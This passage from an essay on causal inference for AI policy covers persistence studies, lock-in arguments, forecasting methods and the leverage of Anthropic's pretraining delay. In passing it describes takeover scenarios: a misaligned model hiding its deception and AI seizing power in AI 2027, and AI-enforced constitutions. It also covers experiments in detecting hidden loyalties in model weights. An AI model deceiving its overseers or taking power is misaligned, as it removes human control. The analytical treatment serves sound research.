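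The sociologist Stanley Lieberson showed in *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991) that even a comparison that includes both outcomes can identify the wrong cause. In his example, two drunk drivers run a red light. One hits a car coming from the right, and the other meets no car and gets home safely. Both drivers were drunk, so someone using the usual logic of comparison would rule out drink as a cause and blame the other car. Lieberson argued that this logic works only if causes always produce their effects, only one cause is at work, causes don't interact, and there are no measurement errors. These conditions rarely hold in politics or business.

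Sekhon argues in *Quality Meets Quantity* that analysts should compare probabilities instead. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had linked social revolutions to foreign threats, and the political scientist Barbara Geddes objected that many threatened countries had no revolution. Those cases refute the claim that threats always cause revolutions, but not the claim that threats make revolutions more likely. If one in ten threatened countries had a revolution, compared with one in a hundred other countries, threats could still be an important cause. Similarly, Mistral's failure to publish on time doesn't show that the Seoul promise was useless.

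Missing cases can also make comparisons misleading. A survey of today's leading AI companies leaves out those whose early choices ruined them, so a risky strategy can look better than it was. In the extreme case, nobody survives to record the outcome. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this biases estimates of extinction risk, because people can only look back on histories that they survived.

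The philosopher Teruji Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* disputes the view that humanity's survival can't count as evidence about extinction risk. Humanity would have had a 45% chance of surviving 80 years at a yearly extinction risk of 1%, and a 92% chance at 0.1%. Surviving those 80 years therefore roughly doubles the odds of the lower risk relative to the higher one if survival counts as ordinary evidence, and leaves the odds unchanged if it doesn't. Smaller disasters leave survivors, so their record is safer to use whichever view is right.

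All these methods require researchers to decide which cases are comparable. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with three EU countries that share a land or sea border with it, and admitted that objective criteria are hard to find. They then dropped each comparison country in turn and got similar results. This is a sensible check, but it can't reveal a problem if all three countries differ from Italy in the same way. Widening the group adds cases but makes them less alike. A researcher studying whether AI companies keep their safety promises could look at five leading developers or at every company that signed the Seoul commitments, and might get a different answer from each group.

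### The dispute over centuries of persistence

Some researchers in economic history appear to avoid the problem of having few cases by comparing hundreds of towns or regions. They find that events centuries ago still affect these places today. For example, Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon reported in 2011 that Africans whose ancestors suffered more from slave raids trust other people less. If such effects are common, early decisions about AI might also have very long-lasting effects.

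The economist Morgan Kelly thinks many of these studies have far less evidence than they appear to. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in climate, wealth, religion and much else, so 500 towns may provide only a few dozen independent observations. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Kelly generated pairs of unrelated artificial maps in which nearby points had similar values. Standard methods often found a strong relationship between the maps anyway, with significance levels wrong by several orders of magnitude.

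This suggests a placebo test, in which researchers repeatedly replace the historical variable with artificial noise that has the same geographical pattern and check whether the real history explains the present any better. In a later paper, Kelly applied this test to twenty persistence studies and found that few did substantially better than noise. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) has since added a second test, which uses artificial outcomes, and a new way to run the original regressions.

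A study may still be right even if its explanation does no better than noise, and some historical effects probably are real. But the test removes much of the support for the general claim that early events usually have effects that last for centuries. A study of AI laws could easily make the same mistake by counting the EU's 27 members as 27 separate decisions, when all of them are subject to the same AI Act.

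### Remedies and what they cost

More observations within each case can show which cause was at work. The researcher Kyle Chan told VOA that barriers to distillation mainly affect the later training used for intermediate releases, while losing overseas computing affects the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. If Moonshot keeps releasing smaller updates but its flagship is delayed, lost computing becomes the more likely explanation. Process tracing uses this kind of evidence. But even many observations of Moonshot may not show how another company would respond.

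Fixing a prediction in advance prevents analysts from choosing the most striking of eight results afterwards. For the remote-access rule, they could decide now which developers count as exposed, which releases count as major, and how long a delay would support the theory. They would then have to wait until at least the middle of 2027, and their definitions might work poorly if, for example, a company called a modest update a flagship. Moonshot's record is also short. Its last two gaps between releases were both about six months, and if the order of the gaps were random, the next would be the longest of the three one time in three.

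Analysts can give bounds when a single estimate would require too many assumptions. Suppose the chip controls did not speed up Chinese developers, and that without the controls Chinese models would not have led American ones on average. Then the controls account for between none and all of the seven-month average lag. This range is wide, but it rules out the claim that the controls have set Chinese models back by two years on average. Someone who believes scarcity sped up Chinese developers by making them more inventive would have to extend the range below zero.

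Sensitivity analysis asks how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn a result. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that the ban raised the share of less experienced developers who were active on a given day by 1.9 percentage points. If activity in Italy would have risen by 1.9 points more than elsewhere that week anyway, the ban had no effect. For a comparison of rates, there is a formula. If companies covered by a law are RR times as likely to publish useful reports as other companies, a hidden factor could explain the whole difference only if its links to both the law and the reports were at least this strong, as ratios:

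RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

When RR is 2, the result is 3.4. A hidden factor that made companies 3.4 times as likely to be covered by the law and 3.4 times as likely to publish useful reports could explain the whole association. Someone who knows the industry has to judge whether such a factor exists, and with five companies there may be several candidates.

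## Arguments that advanced AI could make early outcomes permanent

Past governments, laws and beliefs rarely lasted long without changing, because rulers died, children disagreed with their parents, and rivals invaded. Some philosophers and AI researchers think advanced AI could remove these main causes of change, so the effects of today's decisions about AI might not fade the way the effects of past decisions did.

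In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot. History could likewise reach a permanent end state after centuries of upheaval. To show that this is likely, we would need to know what has kept history changing and why that might stop. The table pairs causes of past change with developments that MacAskill thinks could remove them.

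| Cause of change | What could remove it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Digital minds that don't age, or much longer human lives |
| New generations have different values | The ability to choose the values of AI systems, and perhaps of children |
| People change their minds | Technology for fixing one's own beliefs and preferences |
| Officials drift from the founders' intentions | Institutions that AI enforces |
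| Inventions upset the balance of power | Having little left to invent |
| Leaders make mistakes, or disasters strike | Much better prediction and planning |
| Rivals compete or invade | A single dominant power, or technology that strongly favours defenders |

MacAskill expects many of these developments within years or decades of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, because AGI would greatly speed up research.

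### How AI could enforce a constitution

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in detail that AI-enforced institutions could make early outcomes permanent. They call a feature of the world locked in once there is much less uncertainty than before about how it will turn out in the long run. In global value lock-in, that feature is the values of powerful actors. Many values are possible beforehand, but afterwards all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt others.

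This definition allows for continued change. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after AGI, its system of government might change a great deal over the following centuries, but which country won could still determine the range of possible futures.

MacAskill summarises their argument with the example of a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. It would take four steps:

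1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that AGI the power to enforce it, for instance by making all military and police robots obey the constitution and stop anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights in several places.
4. Reload the original regularly to check that later versions, which keep learning, still have the same goals.

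The second step would solve an old problem for rulers, who can never be sure that their supporters will stay loyal. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that permanent loyalty would be much easier to get from AI supporters than from human ones. The fourth step would be like asking James Madison what he meant by a clause of the US Constitution, instead of having judges interpret it.

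Stored copies protect well against accidents. If three copies each had an independent 1% chance of being lost in a century, the chance of losing all three would be one in a million. But every copy would contain any mistake in the original's goals. The original would also have to handle situations that nobody imagined when its makers trained it. Two versions might give the same answer in every case the constitution's drafters considered, yet give different answers about whether a copied mind gets a vote.

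*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that an AI's goals would persist on their own. It argues that current AI systems have only acquired preferences and lack the bodily mechanisms that make biological values last. This may be a serious problem for an AI that keeps learning, but it matters less for the four steps, which rely on saved copies and inspections to keep the goals constant.

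A country that did not dominate the world could follow the same steps at home, but competitive pressure from outside might still force it to change. MacAskill suggests that two rivals could instead have AI systems enforce a treaty between them. Each would have to verify that the other's military and police AI systems would uphold the treaty. To do that, they would need to understand what a model's weights do far better than anyone does now.

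### MacAskill's three conditions and his estimate

In MacAskill's view, an effect matters in the very long run only if it is path dependent, meaning it could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good we expect the future to be. Which side of the road people drive on is path dependent and might stay the same for centuries, but it hardly affects how good the future is. A law on reporting AI incidents could do a lot of good but not last long enough to meet the second condition.

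Settling space could meet all three without anyone intending it. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets them first can keep them. Letting the first to arrive claim a system would favour the groups that were most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour the richest. Settlement could happen soon after AGI, since MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

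He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. Suppose, for example, that the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. If this century has a one in three chance of settling which it will be, and otherwise leaves the odds unchanged, the expected variance falls by a third. It also falls by about a third if this century is certain to move the odds from 50:50 to about 79:21, in either direction.

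This is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it doesn't measure how much anyone's choices matter. The variance would fall just as much if chance determined the outcome, or if the outcome would have been the same whatever people chose and they only learned what it was.

### Turning ten years in power into ten thousand

A regime might not need any of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years in power very likely, then use those 20 years to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

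He doesn't say how likely each step is to succeed, so suppose the chance is 90%. Ten periods, starting at 10 years and doubling each time, add up to 10,230 years, and the chance of surviving all ten is 0.9^10, or 35%. If every period lasted only 10 years, 35% would be the chance of surviving a single century. But each further period multiplies the chance by another 0.9, so it tends to zero and the regime will certainly fall eventually.

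| Risk of failure in each period | Chance of surviving 10 periods | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 35% | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the period) | 74% | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (half the previous risk) | 81% | 81% |

Whether the regime can last forever therefore depends on how fast the risk falls. It has a chance only if the risks of all future periods add up to a finite number. They add up to 20% in the last row, but in the second row the total grows without limit, even though each risk is smaller than the one before.

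A regime that is certain to fall eventually can still last a very long time. If its risk of falling is a constant 10% per period, it has a 17% chance of surviving 17 periods, which total 1.3 million years. A constant risk per period is a demanding assumption, because the periods get longer and the yearly risk therefore has to fall from about 1% in the first period to about 0.002% in the tenth.

MacAskill suggests that the framers of the US Constitution may already have reached escape velocity. Their liberal values have survived for over 250 years in "modified but recognisable form", and they could last far longer if the United States builds AI-enforced institutions around them. But the constitution's protections for slavery did not survive, so whether the framers reached escape velocity depends on how broadly we describe what survived, just as counts of simultaneous inventions depend on how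 broadly we describe each invention.

He also argues that people who can entrench their power usually try to, and gives examples of religious and political purges. In 16th-century England, Mary I had Protestants burned and made everyone attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. This is good evidence that rulers want lock-in, but Mary's attempt failed as soon as she died. A ruler who didn't die would not face that particular risk.

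### The case that effects wash out

Many people who care about the distant future doubt that present actions can influence it, except by preventing extinction. Tarsney models this doubt in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. In the model, someone puts the world into a better state, hoping that it will stay there rather than remain in a worse one. Two kinds of event can end the benefit of acting early. If the improvement is an AI law, a later government might repeal it, or a similar law might have passed anyway.

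If such events happen at a constant rate of r per year, the difference survives for t years with probability e^(−rt). A 1% yearly chance of repeal and a 1% yearly chance that the law would have passed anyway give a combined rate of about 2%. The difference then has a half-life of about 34 years, a 13% chance of surviving for a century, and less than a two-in-a-billion chance of surviving for a thousand years.

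AI would alter this conclusion only if it removed nearly all of the causes of change. If it eliminated nine tenths of the 2% risk, the half-life would rise to about 350 years, which is a long time in politics but very short compared with the millions of years MacAskill has in mind. A single remaining cause, such as a rival that nobody can defeat, could keep an early outcome from becoming permanent.

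Tarsney uses the model to compare spending $1 million on public health with spending it on preventing human extinction. He deliberately makes most of his assumptions unfavourable to preventing extinction, and applies the rate r only from a thousand years in the future. If people eventually settle other stars, preventing extinction does more expected good as long as r is below about 0.000135 per year, a half-life of roughly 5,000 years. If they never leave the Solar System, r must be below 0.000000012. How long an effect needs to last depends heavily on how large it is. With more generous assumptions about what the money achieves and how much value the Solar System will support, the second threshold rises to 0.006, a half-life of about 115 years.

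Uncertainty about the rate also strengthens the case for long-lasting effects. Suppose r is equally likely to be 2% or 0.01%. The effect then has a 45% chance of surviving for a thousand years, almost all of it from the case where r is 0.01%. Using the average rate of about 1% would wrongly give a 0.004% chance. An effect that has already lasted for centuries probably has the lower rate, so the expected rate falls the longer the effect lasts. But Tarsney worries that this reasoning can make a decision depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, perhaps one in a billion billion or less.

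He suspects that r is higher for reforms of institutions and values than for preventing extinction, because people can undo a reform or achieve it later. This weakens the case for much of what MacAskill hopes to do. *Position* (2026) offers some contrary evidence, citing research that traces differences in values to events whose institutional causes disappeared long ago. That research belongs to the persistence literature, whose statistics Kelly disputes.

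The effects of human extinction may not be permanent either. MacAskill writes in his Forethought essay that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Even if none did, he gives aliens about a 50% chance of settling our part of the universe. In Tarsney's model, either event would cancel the effect of saving humanity, unless the replacement civilisation would be much worse.

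### Changing the shape of the future as well as its timing

Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* represents the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, and the area under the curve is the total value of the future. An advancement shifts the curve left, so that everything happens earlier. An enhancement raises the curve by the same proportion at every point.

If humanity's end date is fixed, their values are approximately:

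- Advancement: (v_end − v_now) × years gained
- Enhancement: proportional increase × v_average × years remaining

Here v is the value of humanity per year. Suppose v is 1 now, soon rises to 10 and stays there, and humanity has a million years left. Bringing everything forward by a year (an advancement) adds 9 units of value, while making every year 1% better (an enhancement) adds 100,000. If humanity had ten million years left, the advancement would still add 9 units, but the enhancement would add a million.

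The comparison is much weaker if the improvement would have happened anyway. If others would have made the same 1% improvement 50 years later, and yearly value stays near 1 until then, acting early adds only half a unit. An improvement that events cancel at a rate of 2% a year, as in the AI law example, also adds about half a unit, because it lasts 50 years on average. Ord considers this a serious challenge to many proposed enhancements. For example, farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably only made it happen sooner.

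Ord thinks that improvements made before a lock-in may best resist the challenge. If humanity's values will become fixed at some point, improving them beforehand could have a lasting effect, and it might be impossible to improve them later. The case for changing the shape of the future therefore relies on the lock-in argument, and people who reject that argument should expect most early choices about AI to affect timing.

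### Is the present unusually influential?

Five years before his Forethought essay, MacAskill argued in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that people today are probably not among the most influential who will ever live. He measured influence as the good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount directly rather than investing it. The question matters in practice because money invested at 5% above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so someone who expects better opportunities later has a strong reason to wait.

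His first argument is about base rates. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With a hundred trillion people, it is one in a hundred million. Raising that second figure to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the person is in the top million as if they are not. A medical trial that just reaches the 5% significance level provides evidence about three times as likely if the treatment works as if it does not. MacAskill concluded that when people seem to be living at the most important time in history, they have probably made a mistake.

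One of MacAskill's examples is Li Si, who urged the king of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si was less clearly mistaken than MacAskill implies. The Qin dynasty collapsed about 15 years after it unified China, but China had emperors until 1912.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that the calculation assumes humanity will survive, whereas many people who think this century is crucial think so because it might be the last. If N is the number of people still to live, in millions, the right starting probability is the average of 1/N over all possible futures, not 1 divided by the average N. A 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last generation contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or one in 77,000, to that average. This alone is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure. Raising one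 in 77,000 to one in ten takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 8,600, which is demanding but no longer absurd.

The correction helps the lock-in argument less, because nearly all of the added probability comes from futures in which humanity ends soon and there is nothing to lock in. A better reply for supporters of the argument is that people alive today are not a random sample. They know they come early, and earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse. MacAskill accepted that living early, on a single planet and during rapid growth could make this period unusual, but he thought these reasons applied about equally to the next few centuries. He also suggested that fast growth might make planning harder, according to *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*.

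MacAskill's second argument is that influence has risen as knowledge has grown, so it will probably keep rising. A well-educated European in 1600 knew almost nothing about the risks to humanity and held moral beliefs that we now deplore, so they would have done better to pass any money on to us. Mogensen replies that the line between spending and investing is unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as spending. The trend is also no reason to prefer waiting if the good that people can do by investing has risen just as fast.

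MacAskill's two positions are compatible, because events in one century could settle much about the future even if a donation would do more good in another century. But by the standards of his earlier paper, we would need very strong evidence to believe that one century will settle a third of the uncertainty about a future that may last billions of years. The later essay supports its mechanisms mostly with informal arguments about technology that doesn't exist yet, and he had previously said that this kind of evidence could not overcome such a low starting probability.

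### Premises that researchers could test now

The most testable premise is that a saved copy of a model can detect changes in later versions. Researchers could train a model to uphold a written constitution, save a copy, and keep training the original on unrelated work. They could secretly train some later versions to break the constitution in rare situations, then measure how often the saved copy detects these changes and how often it raises false alarms. Existing retraining experiments are only a start because they follow effects through just one or two further stages of training. In those experiments, later training on the same subject often weakened the effects.

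A similar experiment could test whether rivals can verify an AI-enforced treaty. One team would hide a loyalty in a model, and another team with full access to the weights would try to find it. A high detection rate against determined opponents would make such treaties much more plausible, though a low rate today wouldn't prove that verification is impossible.

Laboratory tests can't establish the very low failure rates that permanence requires. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly rate of cancellation is below Tarsney's 0.000135, assuming the rate is constant, researchers would need about 22,000 years of combined observation without a failure. They can't run copies of a society, and although they could run 22,000 copies of an AI system for a year each, this would miss any problem that takes longer than a year to develop or that affects all the copies at once.

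The idea of escape velocity implies that the yearly risk of collapse falls as constitutions, ruling parties and treaties get older, and historians could check whether it does. But the average risk can fall even if no single institution becomes safer. Suppose half of all constitutions have a constant 5% risk of being replaced each year and half have a constant 1% risk. The average risk among the survivors falls from 3% at the start to about 1.5% after 50 years, because most of the fragile ones have gone. To find out whether rulers can make their own position safer, historians would have to follow the same regimes before and after a particular step, such as gaining control of the courts, and compare them with similar regimes that tried it and failed.

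## Conditional forecasts, scenarios and estimates of leverage

Companies and governments have to make many decisions about AI before anyone can run tests like these. To compare their options, they can ask forecasters, write scenarios or build mathematical models of AI development. All three methods describe several possible futures, of which at most one will happen.

### What conditional questions ask

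A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome if some earlier event happens. For example, a forecaster might give an AI catastrophe a 10% chance if a model escapes its developer's control by 2030, and a 5% chance if none does. If they also think an escape is 20% likely, they should put the overall risk at 6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 5%). If their overall forecast is different, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

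The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve forecasts, used such questions in *Conditional Trees* (2024). Its researchers asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with exceptionally good forecasting records) which events would most change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They arranged the answers in trees that lead from earlier events to later ones, which produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts so the researchers could work out how informative each question was.

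One simple measure of a question's informativeness is how far its answer would move the forecast on average. In the example above, an escape would raise the forecast by 4 points and the absence of one would lower it by 1, so the average movement is 1.6 points (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1). An event that would raise the forecast to 50% but has only a 1% chance of happening scores lower, at about 0.9. The institute found that the trees' questions resolving by 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The exact multiple is uncertain because only eight people made the forecasts.

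An event can change a forecast without having any leverage over the outcome. For example, an AI's escape might raise the forecast probability of catastrophe only because it reveals that AI is hard to control. Stronger containment would then prevent the escape without changing the risk of catastrophe. Conditional trees are therefore useful for deciding which events to monitor, but choosing an intervention requires an estimate of its causal effect.

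### A treaty that halves the risk and looks useless

Suppose forecasters consider dangerous worlds, where AI is hard to control, and safer worlds, where it is easier, equally likely. Alarming incidents make governments more willing to sign a treaty, so treaties are more common in the dangerous worlds. A treaty halves the risk of catastrophe in both kinds of world.

| | Chance of a treaty | Risk without it | Risk with it |
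|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous worlds | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| Safer worlds | 20% | 5% | 2.5% |

Dangerous worlds make up 80% of the worlds with a treaty, so the correct forecast for catastrophe given a treaty is 8.5% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2.5%). They make up only 20% of the worlds without a treaty, where the correct forecast is 8% (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5%). Imposing the treaty on every world would give a risk of 6.25%, and preventing it in every world would give 12.5%. The do-contrast, which compares these two interventions, is a reduction of 6.25 percentage points. Someone who compared only the two forecasts would wrongly conclude that the treaty is useless or slightly harmful.

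The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a treaty has no effect, but governments sign it in 80% of the safer worlds, where they cooperate well, and in 20% of the dangerous ones. Correct forecasts of the risk would then be 8% with the treaty and 17% without it, so the treaty would appear to cut the risk by more than half.

Forecasters can avoid this by estimating the risk for each kind of world separately and averaging over all worlds. They can also suppose that a lottery decides whether the treaty takes effect, because a lottery is equally likely to choose it in either kind of world. Or they could consider a treaty that passes or fails by a single vote, which removes much, but perhaps not all, of the difference between the worlds.

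Experience may not correct this mistake. If governments sign the treaty, forecasting platforms normally cancel the question about what would happen without it. Even over thousands of questions about worlds like these, forecasts of 8.5% and 8% would get the best average score, and the causal figures, 6.25% and 12.5%, would score worse. A good record on ordinary questions is a reason to trust someone's ordinary forecasts, but it doesn't validate their estimate of what a decision would change.

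### The two endings of *AI 2027*

A scenario describes the steps between a choice and its outcome, which a probability alone leaves out. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes a fictional American company whose AI takes over its research. In October 2027 someone leaks evidence that the company's best model is misaligned, and a committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using it.

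In the "race" ending, they carry on because a Chinese rival is close behind, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, they restrict the model, investigate it and replace it with models whose reasoning people can read. Humans survive, although a small group ends up with enormous power.

The writers had to imagine who would decide, what those people would know and how China would react, so a critic can object to a particular step. But the difference between the endings is not an estimate of the effect of the committee's decision. Several later steps also have to go well in the slowdown ending, including catching the model's deception and building a trustworthy replacement. If four such steps each had a 70% chance of success, a vote to slow down would lead to the good ending only 24% of the time. Added detail makes a story easier to believe even though every added event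 makes it less probable. The race might also end well for a reason the writers did not think of.

The group's later scenario, AI 2040, has more branches. In one that Lifland describes, the United States and China agree to slow down together. In another, negotiations fail and the United States resumes development as slowly as it can without losing to China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives illustrative numbers for a related choice. It supposes that if AI advances at full speed from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, there is a 75% chance that it irreversibly takes power from humans. American limits on how much risk companies may take could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the country ahead of China.

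These figures compare two policies under the same beliefs about how dangerous AI is, so they avoid the treaty example's problem. They are still judgements about a technology nobody has built, and the group says it is highly uncertain about the danger and the speed of progress.

### Running a model with and without a policy

Quantitative models use equations instead of a story. *GATE* (2025) is an economic model that lets users simulate how policies affect investment, automation and growth. The AI Futures Project's model, described in *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), concentrates on AI research. In this model, AI first automates a company's coding, so the company can run experiments faster. AI then gets better at choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. After that, it improves itself without human help. Progress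 may then accelerate or slow down, depending partly on whether AI's judgement improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. A limited supply of chips for experiments restricts how much extra labour can achieve.

To estimate the effect of a policy, an analyst runs the model twice and changes only the policy. No hidden danger can confound this comparison, because the analyst controls everything in the model. But only some of the model's numbers come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model's sensitivity to one number, which sets whether each doubling in the length of AI's tasks is easier than the last. Changing this number could move the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

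The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. In December 2025, Lifland's median date for full coding automation was the middle of 2032. By November 2026, the group expected AI to replace human AI researchers altogether, a harder milestone, in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi gives that a little less than a 50% chance.

A forecast can accurately estimate how long a policy would delay a milestone even if its dates are far off. If it puts the milestone two years too early both with and without the policy, subtracting one date from the other removes the error. But an error in how much AI speeds up its own research also changes the estimated delay, because that speedup determines how much a company is set back by getting its next AI model late.

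### How six weeks become two or three days

Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027 is a case where leverage can be estimated. The run is delayed by at least 42 days, and the AI Futures Project estimates that dangerous capabilities will arrive two to three days later as a result, which is 5% to 7% of that minimum delay.

The table compares this with Lifland's estimates for waiting periods, during which companies may not use a new model for AI research.

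| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A 14-day wait therefore appears to postpone capabilities much more than a 42-day delay in pretraining. This is largely because companies would have to wait again with every new model, whereas Anthropic has postponed one training run. The estimate for the 14-day rule also generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

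Lifland specifies that research continues during the pretraining delay, and this is probably the assumption that matters most. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the next model would let researchers work a fraction g faster than the current one does. Getting it 42 days late costs them 42 × g days of work at their current pace. They later make up the loss at the faster pace, so the delay to any later milestone is:

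42 × g / (1 + g) days

A delay of two to three days implies that the next AI model would make research about 5% to 8% faster. If it would make research 30% faster, the delay would be ten days, and if it would double the speed, the delay would be 21 days. The group's model is much more complex than this calculation, but its result makes sense if each new AI model is only slightly more useful for research than the last.

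That may be true of Anthropic's next model, since the company released its latest models on November 9 and its researchers already have their help. But according to WPXI, METR's researchers estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed AI's own help was much of the reason. If that help is growing quickly, a new generation could easily add more than 8%.

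Several other assumptions could change the result:

- The January training run can use whatever researchers discover before then. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this build-up of unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang". It makes the delay smaller than the formula suggests.
- Pretraining uses a great many chips. If Anthropic spent them on experiments to make future models more capable, the postponement could even speed up research. Using them for safety work or for customers would avoid this.
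- Dozens of engineers have already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following them, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports. A calculation that changes only the training date leaves out the research they would have done.
- Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. A longer delay would have a larger effect, especially if AI was becoming much more useful for research by then.

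Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay that continuing research will offset some of the delay, but by no means all of it. The group's estimate implies that it will offset 93% to 95%. The two statements may describe different outcomes, since Anthropic's next model could arrive nearly six weeks late while a more distant milestone is barely delayed.

Estimates of the delay also depend on when the training would otherwise have started. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. Anthropic did mention a delay of more than a month in its IPO filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic postponed something, but weaker evidence about the exact dates.

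Anthropic is using the delay to make its model weights harder to steal and to fix thousands of internal security weaknesses. If that prevents a theft, the delay will have reduced risk by much more than two or three extra days would by themselves. The AI Futures Project's estimate of the delay's effect on timing doesn't measure this benefit, and timing wasn't Anthropic's main concern.

### If rivals follow, and if they don't

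Suppose Anthropic would reach a dangerous capability first and a rival would follow ten days later. If the postponement slows Anthropic by 2.5 days, the capability arrives 2.5 days later, regardless of what the rival does. If Anthropic had stopped all research and lost the full 42 days, the capability would arrive only ten days later, because the rival would get there first. The delay would be 42 days only if the rival slowed down as well.

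Imitation adds little if each company only postpones pretraining and continues its research. It would add much more if rivals copied a stronger measure, or if Anthropic's example led legislators to require one. By Lifland's figures, a law imposing a 60- to 90-day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by roughly 107 to 152 days. If Anthropic's example made such a law two percentage points more likely, the expected delay would grow by two to three days, as much as the estimated direct effect. Lifland would consider even the law's full delay far too short, since he thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown.

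Some evidence suggests that rivals follow Anthropic. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Anthropic committed in September 2026 to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman soon announced OpenAI would do the same. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. thezvi likes this mechanism but reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators all the access it promised.

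Letting evaluators in probably hurts a company much less than losing weeks of progress. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that each week of restraint gives rivals a chance to release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A few hours after Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. UA.News reports no matching delay from them.

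Even if OpenAI did pause soon, Anthropic might not be the reason. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had already interrupted its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that a new model was extremely good at hacking. Both companies could be responding to the same dangers, just as several companies may have published safety frameworks in response to the same governments.

Rivals also need to know that a pause is real. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses game theory to study this problem between states. In its model, each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry, then repeatedly chooses whether to hold back, race openly or cheat in secret. Restraint is easier to sustain when each side can detect cheating and respond. As AGI approaches, there is less time left to punish a cheater, so detection becomes a weaker deterrent.

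For instance, suppose a state gains 6 units by cheating, has a 50% chance of getting caught, and, if caught, loses 1 unit for each month left before AGI. With 24 months left, the expected penalty is 12, so the state loses more than it gains by cheating. With six months left, the expected penalty is 3, so cheating leaves it better off. Fear of causing a catastrophe can still deter some cheating, but RAND finds that it doesn't deter all.

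An American slowdown could also slow Chinese developers, because they learn from American models and research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies halted, China would take about a year to catch up, although its present lag is only four to eight months. Both estimates assume that much of China's speed depends on American progress. If so, an American slowdown has more leverage than the present gap suggests.

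### Who would take an actor's place

People are replaceable to the extent that someone else would do the same work without them. For example, a safety researcher might do work worth 100 units a year in a new job. If the next-best applicant would have done 90 units, the employer gains only 10 by hiring the researcher. The rejected applicant may add 30 units at another organisation, which would raise the total gain to 40. But the researcher also gave up another job in which they would have added 25 units, so the net gain is 15.

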